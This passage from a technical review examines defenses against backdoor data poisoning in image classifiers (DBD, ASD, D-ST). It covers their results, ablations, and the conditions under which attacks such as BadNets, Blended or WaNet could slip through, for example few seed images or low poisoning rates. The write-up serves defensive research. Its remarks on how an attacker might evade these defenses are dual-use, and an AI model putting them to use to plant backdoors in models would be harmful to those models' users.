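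The same losses are much less useful for picking out the poisoned images. In these experiments the target class was "cat". With BadNets, the 375 images labeled "cat" that had the highest loss were all poisoned, but of the 2,250 with the highest loss, only 1,577 (70 percent) were. Deleting those 2,250 would remove 673 clean images and leave 923 poisoned ones in the data with their false labels. Trusting only the labels of the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss leaves eight poisoned images with false labels. Poisoned images and difficult clean ones have similar losses, so no threshold separates them well, but both have much higher losses than the easy images that DBD needs.

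According to Wang and colleagues, 50 poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor that works more than 90 percent of the time in a CIFAR-10 classifier. In one of their own experiments, they deleted every image whose label disagreed with its neighbors. This removed all but 32 of 1,000 poisoned images, yet a classifier trained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of 68.9 percent. They then restored the deleted images whose neighbors agreed most strongly on a label, and gave them that label. The attack success rate dropped to 4.2 percent, even though the 32 poisoned images were still in the training set.

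This experiment is a good argument for keeping suspicious images instead of deleting them. A patched truck labeled "truck" counteracts a patched truck labeled "cat". DBD's guessed labels can have the same effect, which may be why the 38 WaNet images in its trusted pool did not produce a working backdoor. The two experiments used different triggers and training methods, so they do not show how many poisoned images DBD could tolerate.

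The label-consistent attack is harder to explain. Its poisoned images really are cats, so their loss should be low unless, as Huang and colleagues suggest, the perturbations make them resemble other classes. The counts support this suggestion only in part. Poisoned images made up 25 percent of all images labeled "cat", 43 percent of the 375 with the highest loss, and 33 percent of the 2,250 with the highest loss. The loss therefore distinguished poisoned cats from clean cats only weakly, yet only 13 poisoned cats were in the trusted half.

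The most likely explanation is that the trusted half contained few cats of any kind. Image classifiers often confuse cats with dogs, and DBD ranks all ten classes together, so a difficult class will contribute fewer trusted images than an easy one. If that is right, the low count is partly due to the choice of target class, and an attacker who poisoned a class the network recognizes easily might get more images into the trusted pool.

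### Attack success falls below 2 percent

The table shows Huang and colleagues' main results, in percent. They ran the label-consistent attack at two strengths, changing each pixel by at most 16 or 32 of the 255 brightness levels.

| Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy, no defense | ASR, no defense | Clean accuracy, DBD | ASR, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 94.92 | 100 | 92.41 | 0.96 |
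| CIFAR-10, Blended | 94.14 | 98.25 | 92.18 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.29 | 98.64 | 91.20 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent (16) | 94.90 | 99.33 | 89.67 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent (32) | 94.82 | 99.19 | 91.45 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 80.23 | 90.49 | 80.99 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet subset, Blended | 82.07 | 95.57 | 81.63 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 80.98 | 96.22 | 82.05 | 0.33 |

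DBD stopped every attack in the table. It also kept the attack success rate to at most 0.17 percent in a test with a different network architecture and a set of face photographs of 30 people.

DBD lowers clean accuracy somewhat more than the paper's summary suggests. Huang and colleagues write that the loss is less than 2 percentage points against attacks that change labels, but their CIFAR-10 results show losses of 2.5 points for BadNets and 3.1 for WaNet. The loss is 5.2 points for the weaker label-consistent attack. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy rose slightly under two of the three attacks. That test set has only 1,500 pictures, so the gains amount to about 11 and 16 more correct answers and may be due to chance.

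Small differences in attack success rate also mean little here, because rerunning the same defense can evidently shift the rate by more than a percentage point. The trained models released with the SCLBD code have almost the same clean accuracy as those in the paper, but their attack success rate for Blended is 0.31 percent instead of 1.73.

Some of the attack success rates are lower than ordinary mistakes would produce. The model trained under the weaker label-consistent attack misclassified about 10 percent of clean test images. If such errors were spread evenly over the other classes, it would label roughly 100 of the 9,000 triggered test images "cat", but it labeled only about one that way. Perhaps the network predicted other classes for most of the patched images in the suspicious pool and so learned to treat the patch as evidence against "cat". It may also have predicted "cat" too rarely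 in general, which would fit both the loss of clean accuracy and the shortage of cats in the trusted pool.

DBD also remained effective when Huang and colleagues varied the attack. They moved the BadNets patch to five different positions and tried four sizes, from a single pixel to a four-by-four square, and the attack success rate stayed between 0.51 and 1.41 percent. The rate was 0.4 percent against an attack that draws its triggers from a distribution instead of using a fixed one. It was below 0.5 percent at both strengths of the label-consistent attack when they lowered the poisoning rate from 2.5 to 0.6 percent. An attack they designed specifically against DBD also failed.

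DBD also prevented the backdoor on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates of up to 20 percent, with little loss of clean accuracy. At 20 percent, 10,000 images are poisoned and 40,000 are clean, which is still enough to fill the half of the training set that keeps its labels. Filling that half with only clean images takes 25,000 of the 40,000, or 62.5 percent, compared with 53 percent at the usual rate, so the margin for error is smaller.

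A defender has to choose only one setting, the size of the trusted pool. Trusting only 30 percent of the images still gave fairly high clean accuracy, because the backbone was already good and MixMatch can work with few labels. A much larger pool is risky because it can include enough poisoned images to recreate the backdoor during fine-tuning, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A defender who does not know the poisoning rate is therefore safer with a small pool. BackdoorBench's documentation for its version of the method, *defense.dbd*, treats the presumed share of poisoned data as a setting and warns users to choose it carefully.

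The choice of SimCLR matters less. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with MoCo-V2 or BYOL, two other ways to learn features without labels, the attack success rate never exceeded 1.3 percent in any of the four attacks, and clean accuracy stayed between 90 and 93 percent.

### What each stage contributes

Huang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the defense one at a time to see which ones make it effective. The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate on CIFAR-10, in percent.

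| Version | BadNets | WaNet | Blended | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.92 / 100 | 94.29 / 98.64 | 94.14 / 98.25 | 94.82 / 99.19 |
| DBD, but with a backbone trained on the labels | 93.66 / 100 | 81.91 / 98.40 | 93.47 / 99.93 | 90.70 / 98.50 |
| Frozen SimCLR backbone, layer trained with cross-entropy | 82.25 / 5.20 | 80.29 / 9.48 | 81.85 / 12.19 | 82.08 / 5.87 |
| Same, with symmetric cross-entropy | 82.34 / 5.12 | 81.15 / 7.08 | 82.30 / 6.24 | 81.81 / 5.43 |
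| Same, then layer tuned on trusted images only | 78.94 / 4.02 | 78.51 / 5.87 | 78.78 / 3.70 | 77.44 / 1.44 |
| Full DBD | 92.41 / 0.96 | 91.20 / 0.39 | 92.18 / 1.73 | 91.45 / 0.34 |

DBD must learn the features without labels to work. When the backbone was trained on the labels and the rest of DBD was left unchanged, the attacks succeeded at least 98.4 percent of the time. Such a backbone already detects the trigger, so poisoned images have a low loss and keep their labels. If all 2,500 poisoned images did so, they would make up 10 percent of the labeled images, twice their share of the original dataset. Removing the labels from the other half of the dataset would then make the problem worse, because all of those labels would be correct.

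Training only a classifier layer on a frozen SimCLR backbone defeats most of the attack, even though the layer trains on every false label. This answers much of Gao and colleagues' objection. With symmetric cross-entropy, the attack success rate was between 5 and 7 percent, and part of that comes from ordinary errors. A classifier that is right 82 percent of the time would assign 2 percent of the images to the target class if its mistakes were spread evenly, and probably more when that class is "cat". The objection is stronger for Blended with plain cross-entropy, where the attack success rate was 12.19 percent. The Blended trigger covers the whole picture, so it survives cropping better than a corner patch and may well leave traces in the features.

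Symmetric cross-entropy plays a modest role in DBD. It halved the rate for Blended and lowered it somewhat for WaNet, but made almost no difference for BadNets and the label-consistent attack.

Tuning the classifier layer on the trusted images alone lowered the attack success rate further, as one would expect after removing nearly all the false labels. It also reduced clean accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points. The trusted images are the ones the network already classifies well, so a layer tuned only on them is not trained on difficult ones.

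DBD already resists attacks before its last step, but its clean accuracy is below 80 percent. Fine-tuning the whole network with MixMatch then raises clean accuracy to above 91 percent and cuts attack success to less than 2 percent. However, this step both lets the backbone adapt to the ten classes and adds 25,000 images without labels. None of the versions in the table fine-tunes the whole network on the trusted half alone, so the ablation does not measure how much of the improvement comes from keeping the suspicious images.

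## The adaptive splitting defense, 2023

DBD has to train a backbone without labels before it can separate trusted images from suspicious ones. The adaptively splitting dataset-based defense (ASD), which Gao and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, skips this separate step and starts from a few images known to be clean. ASD reselects its pool of trusted images at every epoch, first choosing images with a low loss and later choosing those whose labels a copy of the model is slow to learn.

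### Two pools and three decisions

Gao and colleagues treat every defense that acts during training as a way of managing a trusted pool $D_C$ and a suspicious pool $D_P$. The defender has to decide how to start the pools, how to update them, and what to do with the suspicious images. If the defender drops the suspicious labels, training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in D_C} \mathcal{L}_s(x, y; \theta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x \in D_P} \mathcal{L}_u(x; \theta),$$

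where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_s$ is a loss that uses the label and $\mathcal{L}_u$ is one that does not. The MixMatch loss has this form. The framework puts three defenses side by side:

| Defense | Start of the pools | Updates | Use of the suspicious images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 20 epochs with a modified loss | None after the first split | Unlearning |
| DBD | SimCLR, then a classifier layer trained on all labels | Every epoch | Training without labels |
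| ASD | Ten clean images per class | Every epoch | Training without labels |

ABL fits the framework only loosely, because it needs the labels of the suspicious images in order to unlearn them.

One of Gao and colleagues' two complaints about DBD is that SimCLR makes it slow to start. This is fair, but they made the contrast larger than necessary by running SimCLR for 1,000 epochs in their own experiments, ten times as many as Huang and colleagues used for their defense.

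Their other complaint, that training the classifier layer on false labels might plant the backdoor, is weaker, as Huang and colleagues' ablation showed.

ASD replaces both steps with the clean seed images. Much of the rest comes from DBD, and Gao and colleagues based their published code mainly on DBD's. Like DBD, ASD ranks images by symmetric cross-entropy, keeps the labels on half of the dataset for much of the training, and trains with MixMatch.

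### From 100 trusted images to 1,200

On CIFAR-10, ASD starts with a randomly initialized network, 100 labeled seed images and the whole poisoned dataset without its labels. For the first 60 epochs, the warm-up, the seeds stay in the trusted pool. Every five epochs, the pool grows by ten images per class. ASD fills the new places with the images in each class that have the lowest loss, and it chooses them afresh each epoch. After $e$ completed epochs, the pool holds

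$$10 + 10\left\lfloor \frac{e}{5} \right\rfloor$$

images per class. In the last five epochs of the warm-up this comes to 120 per class, or 1,200 in all, which is 2.4 percent of the training set. Only 100 of them are certain to be clean.

Such a small pool is easy to keep clean. The target class in these experiments is usually "cat". At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, about 7,500 images are labeled "cat", and 2,500 of them are poisoned pictures of other things. ASD needs only 110 cats besides its seeds, so it can take the easiest 2 percent of the 5,000 genuine ones. MixMatch's results with 250 labels suggest that a small number of labels is also enough to get the model started.

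The same schedule is less conservative for datasets with more classes. GTSRB has 43, so its pool would reach 5,160 images by the end of the warm-up, which is 13 percent of the training set and still well below half.

ASD fills the pool class by class because some classes are much easier than others. If it took the images with the lowest loss in the whole dataset, most of them could come from a few easy classes. The model would then see few labeled images from a harder class, such as cats, and become worse at recognizing them. The loss on cats would rise, and even fewer cats would enter the pool. When Gao and colleagues ranked the whole dataset together during the warm-up, clean accuracy fell sharply, which they attributed to class imbalance.

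The defense failed when Gao and colleagues removed the warm-up, as expected, because a model trained on only 100 labels then had to choose 25,000 images to treat as clean. The defense also performed poorly when the pool grew too fast. A half-trained model gives high losses to many ordinary images as well as to poisoned ones, so a large pool is likely to include both.

### Half of the dataset, whatever the class

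After epoch 60, ASD ranks all the training images together and treats the 50 percent with the lowest loss as clean. This enlarges the clean pool from 1,200 images to 25,000, and the seed images are no longer guaranteed a place in it. This phase lasts 30 epochs.

ASD now ignores classes because a quota for each class would help the attacker. Suppose the poisoning rate is 20 percent and the defense trusts the lower-loss half of every class. If the attacker has relabeled 10,000 images as cats, 15,000 images carry the label "cat" and only 5,000 of them are genuine. The defense would have to trust 7,500 images from that class, so even a perfect ranking would include 2,500 poisoned ones. When ASD ranks the whole dataset together, it can fill all 25,000 places from the 40,000 clean images, with no minimum number of cats.

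In experiments where Gao and colleagues kept the class-by-class selection after the warm-up, BadNets broke the defense at a 20 percent poisoning rate. The attack success rate against the standard version was 0.9 percent at the same poisoning rate.

A pool chosen by low loss has a different weakness. It contains images that the model already classifies well, so the model learns little from them. The suspicious pool holds the poisoned images together with clean hard images, which the model fits badly, such as a truck seen from an odd angle. The model has to predict the labels of these hard images, and it is often wrong. When Gao and colleagues stopped ASD before its last phase, clean accuracy was only about 80 percent.

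DBD splits the images by loss in the same way and its accuracy drops less, but it starts with a good backbone and fine-tunes for longer. ASD has neither advantage, so it needs another way to recover the hard images.

### The meta-split trusts what a copy learns slowly

Hard clean images and poisoned images both have a high loss, so ranking by loss cannot separate them. For the last 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, ASD instead ranks images by how easily training reduces their loss. Gao and colleagues call this the meta-split, after meta-learning, which uses a temporary copy of a model to test the effect of a training step.

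At each epoch, ASD copies the current model $f_\theta$ and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole poisoned dataset with all the given labels. Each step uses ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \theta' - \beta \, \nabla_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\left(f_{\theta'}(x), y\right).$$

Gao and colleagues set the learning rate $\beta$ to 0.015 and used batches of 128 images, so the copy takes about 390 steps. They updated only the classifier layer and half of the layers that compute features. ASD then measures how far the symmetric cross-entropy of each image has fallen,

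$$r(x,y) = \ell_{\text{SCE}}\left(f_{\theta}(x), y\right) - \ell_{\text{SCE}}\left(f_{\theta'}(x), y\right),$$

and trusts the half of the dataset with the smallest $r$. It discards the copy, which may well contain the backdoor by now, and trains the real model on the new pools with MixMatch.

The following made-up probabilities show the idea. The losses use the weights that Wang and colleagues chose for symmetric cross-entropy on CIFAR-10.

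| Image and given label | Probability of the label before | After | Loss before | After | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-angle truck, "truck" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.10 | 3.59 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary truck, "truck" | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Patched truck, "cat" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.42 | 0.08 | 4.34 |

The odd-angle truck and the patched truck start with nearly the same loss. After one epoch on the given labels, the copy has learned that the patch means "cat", so the patched truck's loss has dropped, while the odd-angle truck's loss is still high. The ordinary truck's loss drops by an amount between these two. It can still drop because MixMatch trains on blended labels, which keeps the model from becoming too confident even on easy images. ASD therefore ranks the odd-angle truck as the most trustworthy of the three and the patched truck as the least.

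The choice of loss matters here, although it makes no difference to the earlier rankings. If the probability of the given label rises from $p$ to $p'$, the fall in symmetric cross-entropy is

$$r = \alpha \log \frac{p'}{p} + C\,(p' - p),$$

where $C$ is 4 and $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the example. Suppose a very hard clean image goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ordinary cross-entropy falls by 4.6, as much as that of the patched truck, even though the model still almost rules out the correct label. Its symmetric cross-entropy falls by only 0.5.

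In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) studied the losses that DBD and ASD use. They concluded that the reverse term, $C(1-p)$, accounts for most of the separation between poisoned and clean images, and they recommend using it alone. This change would not alter the order of the images in a defense that treats the lowest-loss half as clean. In the meta-split, it would remove the part of $r$ that rewards small changes in very small probabilities.

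Gao and colleagues tested whether the meta-split finds hard images by counting how many of the 5,000 clean images with the largest losses entered the trusted pool. ASD did select such images. They also added the meta-split to DBD, which then reached over 91 percent clean accuracy in far less training time, with an attack success rate below 4 percent. DBD has no seed images, so the meta-split itself evidently does not need them.

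### Why a copy learns the poison first, and when it might not

The meta-split relies on ABL's observation that a network learns poisoned images faster than clean ones. Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients, the changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on each image. In a classifier under a Blended attack, the poisoned images had larger gradients than the clean images, and their gradients pointed in more similar directions, especially early in training. The poisoned images show many different things but all carry the same label, so fitting them takes large changes that mostly point the same way.

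The copy in the meta-split also learns the poison quickly because it starts from a model that already classifies most clean images correctly, so those images contribute little to its gradients. Much of the remaining error comes from the poisoned images. Unlike clean images that are hard to classify, the poisoned images can be fitted with one simple rule about the trigger, and learning that rule removes nearly all of the error on them.

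This reasoning fails if the model already has a backdoor when the meta-split begins. A patched truck that the model classifies as "cat" with a probability of 0.80 has a small loss, which cannot fall much. Its $r$ would be the same as that of the ordinary truck in the table, so it could enter the trusted pool with its false label. More training on that label would strengthen the backdoor. The meta-split therefore cannot correct a failed warm-up, and ASD still depends on its seeds long after it stops guaranteeing them a place in the pool.

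Some poisoned images are also slow to learn. Wu and colleagues found that the loss on BadNets images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, probably because random crops and flips disturbed the small patch, but the attack still worked. Li and colleagues found that two attacks that work on the network's internal features slowed the fall in loss on poisoned images. They also warn that an average can hide individual poisoned images whose loss stayed high. Several strong attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If 4 percent of 2,500 poisoned images were as slow to learn as hard clean ones, the meta-split could admit 100 of them.

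ASD stopped BadNets in Gao and colleagues' tests, so the meta-split can work even when a model learns the backdoor slowly in an ordinary training run. Wu and colleagues trained from scratch, whereas ASD's copy of the model already recognizes ordinary objects.

Low poisoning rates are a more serious worry. A batch of 128 images contains about six poisoned ones at a rate of 5 percent and about one at 1 percent. Wu and colleagues found that poison is learned more slowly as the rate falls, and that at 0.1 percent the poisoned images are too few to dominate the updates, despite their large gradients. Gao and colleagues tested three dirty-label attacks at several rates. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with ASD, in percent:

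| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 15% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The two highest values both occur at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. They are still low, and the difference is small enough that chance may explain part of it. But 1 percent is the lowest rate tested, and Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks succeed almost every time at 0.5 percent, so an attacker would have good reason to poison fewer images than Gao and colleagues did.

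The meta-split's settings can train the copy too much or too little. If the copy trains for several epochs, it learns the clean hard images too. Their losses then fall a lot, so they stay in the suspicious pool and clean accuracy drops. If the learning rate is too low or too few layers are updated, the copy does not improve even on the easy images, which are then selected instead of the hard ones, and accuracy also drops. Updating every layer is risky when there is little poison, because the gap between poisoned and clean images shrinks. In Gao and colleagues' test at a 1 percent poisoning rate, updating every layer let in more poisoned images, and the model learned the backdoor.

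Gao and colleagues changed the learning rate to 0.02 for a dataset of faces and to 0.01 for MobileNet, a small network. A defender with a new dataset would have to choose a learning rate without being able to measure the attack success rate. The defender could use clean accuracy to detect some poor choices, but not to detect a working backdoor.

Clean images can also fail the test. Suppose a dataset contains a few hundred similar pictures of an unusual kind of truck, and the model fits them poorly. The copy might learn them as a group within one epoch, as it does with the trigger, and ASD would keep them out of the trusted pool. The model would then guess their labels, and any mistakes would barely lower average accuracy.

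### Low attack success at a small cost in accuracy

On CIFAR-10, ASD kept the attack success rate to an average of 1.1 percent over six attacks, with an average clean accuracy of 93.3 percent. The table also includes Gao and colleagues' results on a subset of VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. The subset has 30 people and 9,000 training images. All values in the table are percentages.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR | Faces, clean accuracy | Faces, ASR |
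|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.4 | 1.2 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Blended | 93.7 | 1.6 | 91.8 | 0.6 |
| WaNet | 93.1 | 1.7 | 91.2 | 0.8 |
| Input-aware | 93.2 | 1.3 | 92.1 | 0.4 |
| Refool | 93.5 | 0 | 90.4 | 0.5 |
| Label-consistent | 93.1 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 93.3 | 1.1 | 91.4 | 0.5 |

Without a defense, the attacks on the face data succeeded 99.3 percent of the time on average, and clean accuracy was 91.4 percent, the same as with ASD. On CIFAR-10, ASD lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.5 points under BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack. When the CIFAR-10 training set contained no poison, ASD reached 93.8 percent, so using it on harmless data reduces accuracy only slightly. Gao and colleagues report that it also defended successfully on GTSRB and a 30-class subset of ImageNet.

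The CIFAR-10 results in the table are somewhat better than a typical run. Gao and colleagues repeated four of the attacks five times each, with different random seed images. The mean attack success rates were 1.9 percent for BadNets, 1.5 for Blended, 2.0 for WaNet and 2.2 for the label-consistent attack, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 0.8. These average 1.9 percent, compared with 1.35 for the same attacks in the table. Mean clean accuracy was between 92.5 and 93.2 percent. ASD still clearly prevents the backdoor, but a one-point difference between it and another defense means little.

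The choice of target class made little difference. With each of the first five CIFAR-10 classes as the target, no attack succeeded more than 2.1 percent of the time. Against ASD, the label-consistent attack succeeded 1.4 percent of the time when the target was "automobile" and 0.9 percent when it was "cat". The result for "automobile", an easier class, is useful because the attack's failure against DBD might have been due to the difficulty of recognizing cats. Gao and colleagues also moved the BadNets patch to five positions and varied its size from one pixel to a four-by-four square. The attack success rate stayed between 0.8 and 2.2 percent.

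Two further attacks test whether ASD works only when the poisoned images share a single trigger or a single target class. In the first, an encoder network adds a different, nearly invisible pattern to each image. ASD reduced this attack's success rate from 100 to 2.1 percent. In the second, the attacker relabels each poisoned image as the next class in the list, so airplanes become automobiles and automobiles become birds. ASD reduced the success rate from 89.6 to 3.6 percent, which is somewhat higher than for most attacks with one target. To learn this backdoor, a network has to recognize both the trigger and the object, and the gradients of the poisoned images no longer point toward one class. Both could make the poisoned images slower to learn and more like the hard clean images.

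ASD also worked with other networks, though less consistently. When VGG-11, MobileNet or DenseNet-121 replaced ResNet-18, attack success rates ranged from 0.7 to 4.6 percent. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points, for VGG-11 under the Blended attack. Two of the twelve tests are uninformative because the label-consistent attack hardly worked on MobileNet and DenseNet-121 even without a defense.

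The defense is not very sensitive to the size of the trusted pool. When Gao and colleagues varied the pool from 30 to 70 percent of the dataset in the last two phases, clean accuracy stayed above 90 percent and attack success stayed below 5 percent. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the dataset has 47,500 clean images and a 70 percent pool needs only 35,000, so a good ranking could fill it without including poisoned images. At much higher poisoning rates, there would not be enough clean images to fill a pool that large.

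### What happens to the poison that remains

Some poisoned images enter the trusted pool. Gao and colleagues report a highest "split rate of poisoned samples" of 1.2 percent under WaNet and 1.1 percent under the input-aware attack. They do not define the rate precisely, so 1.2 percent could mean 300 poisoned images if it is a share of a 25,000-image pool, or 30 if it is a share of the 2,500 poisoned images in the dataset.

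Three hundred poisoned images would be more than enough to plant a backdoor in ordinary training, so the suspicious pool would have to counteract them. That pool contains more than 2,000 other poisoned images, and the model trains on its own predicted labels for these, which are mostly their true classes.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this process with the input-aware attack. For an image of a dog with a trigger and the false label "cat", the model's top prediction early in training was "horse", with a score of 0.15. It later changed to "dog", with a score of 0.36 and then 0.77. A wrong prediction such as "horse" does not improve clean accuracy, but it also does not strengthen the backdoor.

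Any semi-supervised method can replace MixMatch in this step, and Gao and colleagues describe two alternatives. Unsupervised data augmentation (UDA) trains on lightly and heavily altered copies of an image, much as FixMatch does. ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch, also uses heavy alterations and adds a side task in which the model must recognize whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Heavy alterations could help a defender for the same reason as in SimCLR.

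### How many seeds, and how clean

ASD needs enough seed images. Gao and colleagues reduced the number on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 50 and then to 10, one for each class. The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in percent.

| Attack | 10 seed images | 50 seed images | 100 seed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.6 / 0 | 91.4 / 4.8 | 93.4 / 1.2 |
| Blended | 92.5 / 99.1 | 86.8 / 10.4 | 93.7 / 1.6 |
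| WaNet | 85.9 / 99.7 | 92.7 / 6.2 | 93.1 / 1.7 |
| Label-consistent | 93.0 / 3.6 | 93.0 / 2.4 | 93.1 / 0.9 |

With ten seeds, Blended and WaNet defeated the defense completely. The Blended result is especially troubling because a clean accuracy of 92.5 percent would not alert a defender. One picture of a cat is little evidence of what cats look like in general, so an early ranking based on it can easily admit poisoned images. The label-consistent attack failed even with ten seeds, perhaps because its false evidence is weaker.

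The seeds also have to be almost all clean. ASD still worked with one to three poisoned images among the 100 seeds, but with four, the Blended attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. Every poisoned image in a dirty-label attack carries the target label, so the four poisoned images were four of the ten seeds with that label.

A defender therefore cannot safely draw seeds at random from the poisoned dataset. At an overall poisoning rate of 5 percent, a third of the images labeled "cat" are poisoned, because the poison is concentrated in that class. Ten images drawn at random from that class would include more than three poisoned ones on average, and the chance of four or more is about 44 percent.

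Somebody has to inspect the seeds, which is why Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, object to defenses that rely on clean reference data. The objection is not very strong for CIFAR-10, because a person can look at 100 pictures in a few minutes, and a truck labeled "cat" is easy to spot even if its trigger is invisible. But the work grows with the number of classes. Ten seeds for each of 1,000 classes would be 10,000 pictures, and checking the labels may require an expert if the classes are bird species or types of tumor. Inspection is also less reliable against clean-label poison, whose labels are correct.

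Gao and colleagues took the seed images from ImageNet and used them to defend a model trained on CIFAR-10, and the defense still worked. A defender could therefore avoid inspecting the poisoned dataset by getting the seeds from a source the attacker hasn't tampered with. However, both collections contain ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles, so the result is weaker evidence that everyday photographs could serve as seeds for a model trained on medical scans.

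## Other ways to find the suspicious images, 2022 to 2024

DBD sorts the images before its network has learned the backdoor, and ASD's meta-split lets only a temporary copy learn the false labels. Four defenses published between 2022 and 2024 rely much more on a backdoored network, which they train on purpose and use to find the images that carry the trigger. Their main signal is how far an image's features move when the image is rotated, how confident the network's prediction is, or how strongly certain parts of the network respond, rather than the loss on the given label. Three of the four then train on suspicious images without their labels, and the fourth does not.

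### D-ST rotates images to expose the trigger

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) described the weakness that the earliest of these defenses exploits. A backdoor with a fixed trigger is sensitive to any difference between the trigger in the training images and the trigger in a test image, such as a change of position. The paper proposed flipping or rescaling each test image before classifying it. This can protect the user of a finished model but does not remove the backdoor.

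*Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (Chen, Wu and Wang, NeurIPS 2022) uses the same weakness to sort training images. Its method, Distinguishment and Secure Training (D-ST), first trains a network for two epochs on the whole poisoned dataset with the given labels. It leaves out the usual random crops and flips, which would make the trigger harder to learn. After two epochs, the backdoor already works on more than 90 percent of the poisoned training images.

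D-ST then rotates each image by a random angle, shifts it, and measures how far its features move:

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(\tau(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

$f(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$ and $\tau$ for the rotation and shift. Suppose a network has two features, the first for the patch and the second for trucks. A patched truck might start at (0.9, 0.1), because the patch dominates. After the rotation and shift, the network no longer detects the patch but still detects the truck, so the features become (0.1, 0.7) and $\Delta$ is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00. An ordinary truck might move from (0, 0.9) to (0, 0.7), which gives a $\Delta$ of only 0.04.

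This works less well for clean-label attacks. When a patched cat loses its trigger, it moves from the cluster of patched cats to the nearby cluster of ordinary cats, so the poisoned and clean images overlapped in the researchers' first tests. They then added a short extra round of training that pushes the average features of different classes apart, and the poisoned and clean images separated under these attacks too.

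### What the uncertain images are for

D-ST treats the 20 percent of images with the smallest $\Delta$ as clean, the 5 percent with the largest as poisoned, and the other 75 percent as uncertain. On CIFAR-10 these groups contain 10,000, 2,500 and 37,500 images.

Most dirty-label attacks in the main experiments poisoned 4,500 of the 50,000 images, so even a perfect ranking would leave 2,000 poisoned images outside the poisoned group. A defense with only two groups would have to either trust the labels of such images or train the model against those labels. Trusting the label of a poisoned image strengthens the backdoor, and training against the label of a clean image lowers accuracy. D-ST can avoid both mistakes by placing images with an unclear ranking in the third group and training on them without their labels.

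After sorting, D-ST trains a new network from scratch. Like DBD, it learns the features first and the classifier layer afterward. For the uncertain and poisoned images, it uses a SimCLR-style loss, which pulls together two altered copies of the same picture. For the clean group $\hat D_c$, it uses a supervised version that also pulls together different pictures with the same label. With $\hat D_p$ for the poisoned group and $\hat D_u$ for the uncertain one, the loss has the form

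$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \sum_{x \in \hat D_p \cup \hat D_u} \ell_{\text{self}}(x) \;+ \sum_{\substack{x_i, x_j \in \hat D_c \\ y_i = y_j}} \ell_{\text{sup}}(x_i, x_j).$$

The researchers call this semi-supervised contrastive learning. DBD's feature stage, by contrast, uses no labels at all.

The second stage trains only the classifier layer, with a "mixed" cross-entropy loss. If $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the label $y$ attached to image $x$, the loss is

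$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\frac{1}{|\hat D_c|}\sum_{(x,y) \in \hat D_c} \log p_y(x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_p}{|\hat D_p|}\sum_{(x,y) \in \hat D_p} \log p_y(x).$$

Minimizing the first term raises the probability of the trusted labels, while minimizing the second lowers the probability of the labels in the poisoned group, so the model unlearns them. The weight $\lambda_p$ is 0.001 because larger values reduced clean accuracy.

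D-ST leaves the uncertain images out of this stage and never assigns them pseudo-labels. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore can't strengthen the backdoor, as they could in DBD or ASD, but there are also no correct ones to counteract the poison that slips into the clean group.

### D-ST's results depend partly on unlearning

Chen, Wu and Wang set the poisoning rate to 10 percent. Besides familiar attacks, they used Trojan, whose trigger is a patch computed to activate chosen neurons, and SIG, a clean-label attack that adds faint wavy stripes to images of the target class. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes. All values are percentages, and dashes mark attacks with no reported result.

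| Attack | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.77 | 0.03 | 68.43 | 0.12 |
| BadNets, each class relabeled as the next | 89.22 | 2.05 | – | – |
| Trojan | 93.72 | 0.00 | 68.04 | 0.08 |
| Blended, stripes | 93.59 | 0.00 | 67.63 | 0.00 |
| Blended, Hello Kitty | 91.82 | 0.00 | 67.06 | 0.00 |
| SIG | 90.07 | 0.00 | – | – |
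| Label-consistent | 90.46 | 6.40 | – | – |
| Average | 91.66 | 1.21 | 67.79 | 0.05 |

A network that learned its features from all the given labels, and so kept most of the backdoors, averaged 93.43 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.12 percent on CIFAR-100. D-ST was 1.8 and 3.3 points lower. The larger loss on CIFAR-100 is unsurprising, since 20 percent of that dataset is only about 100 labeled pictures per class.

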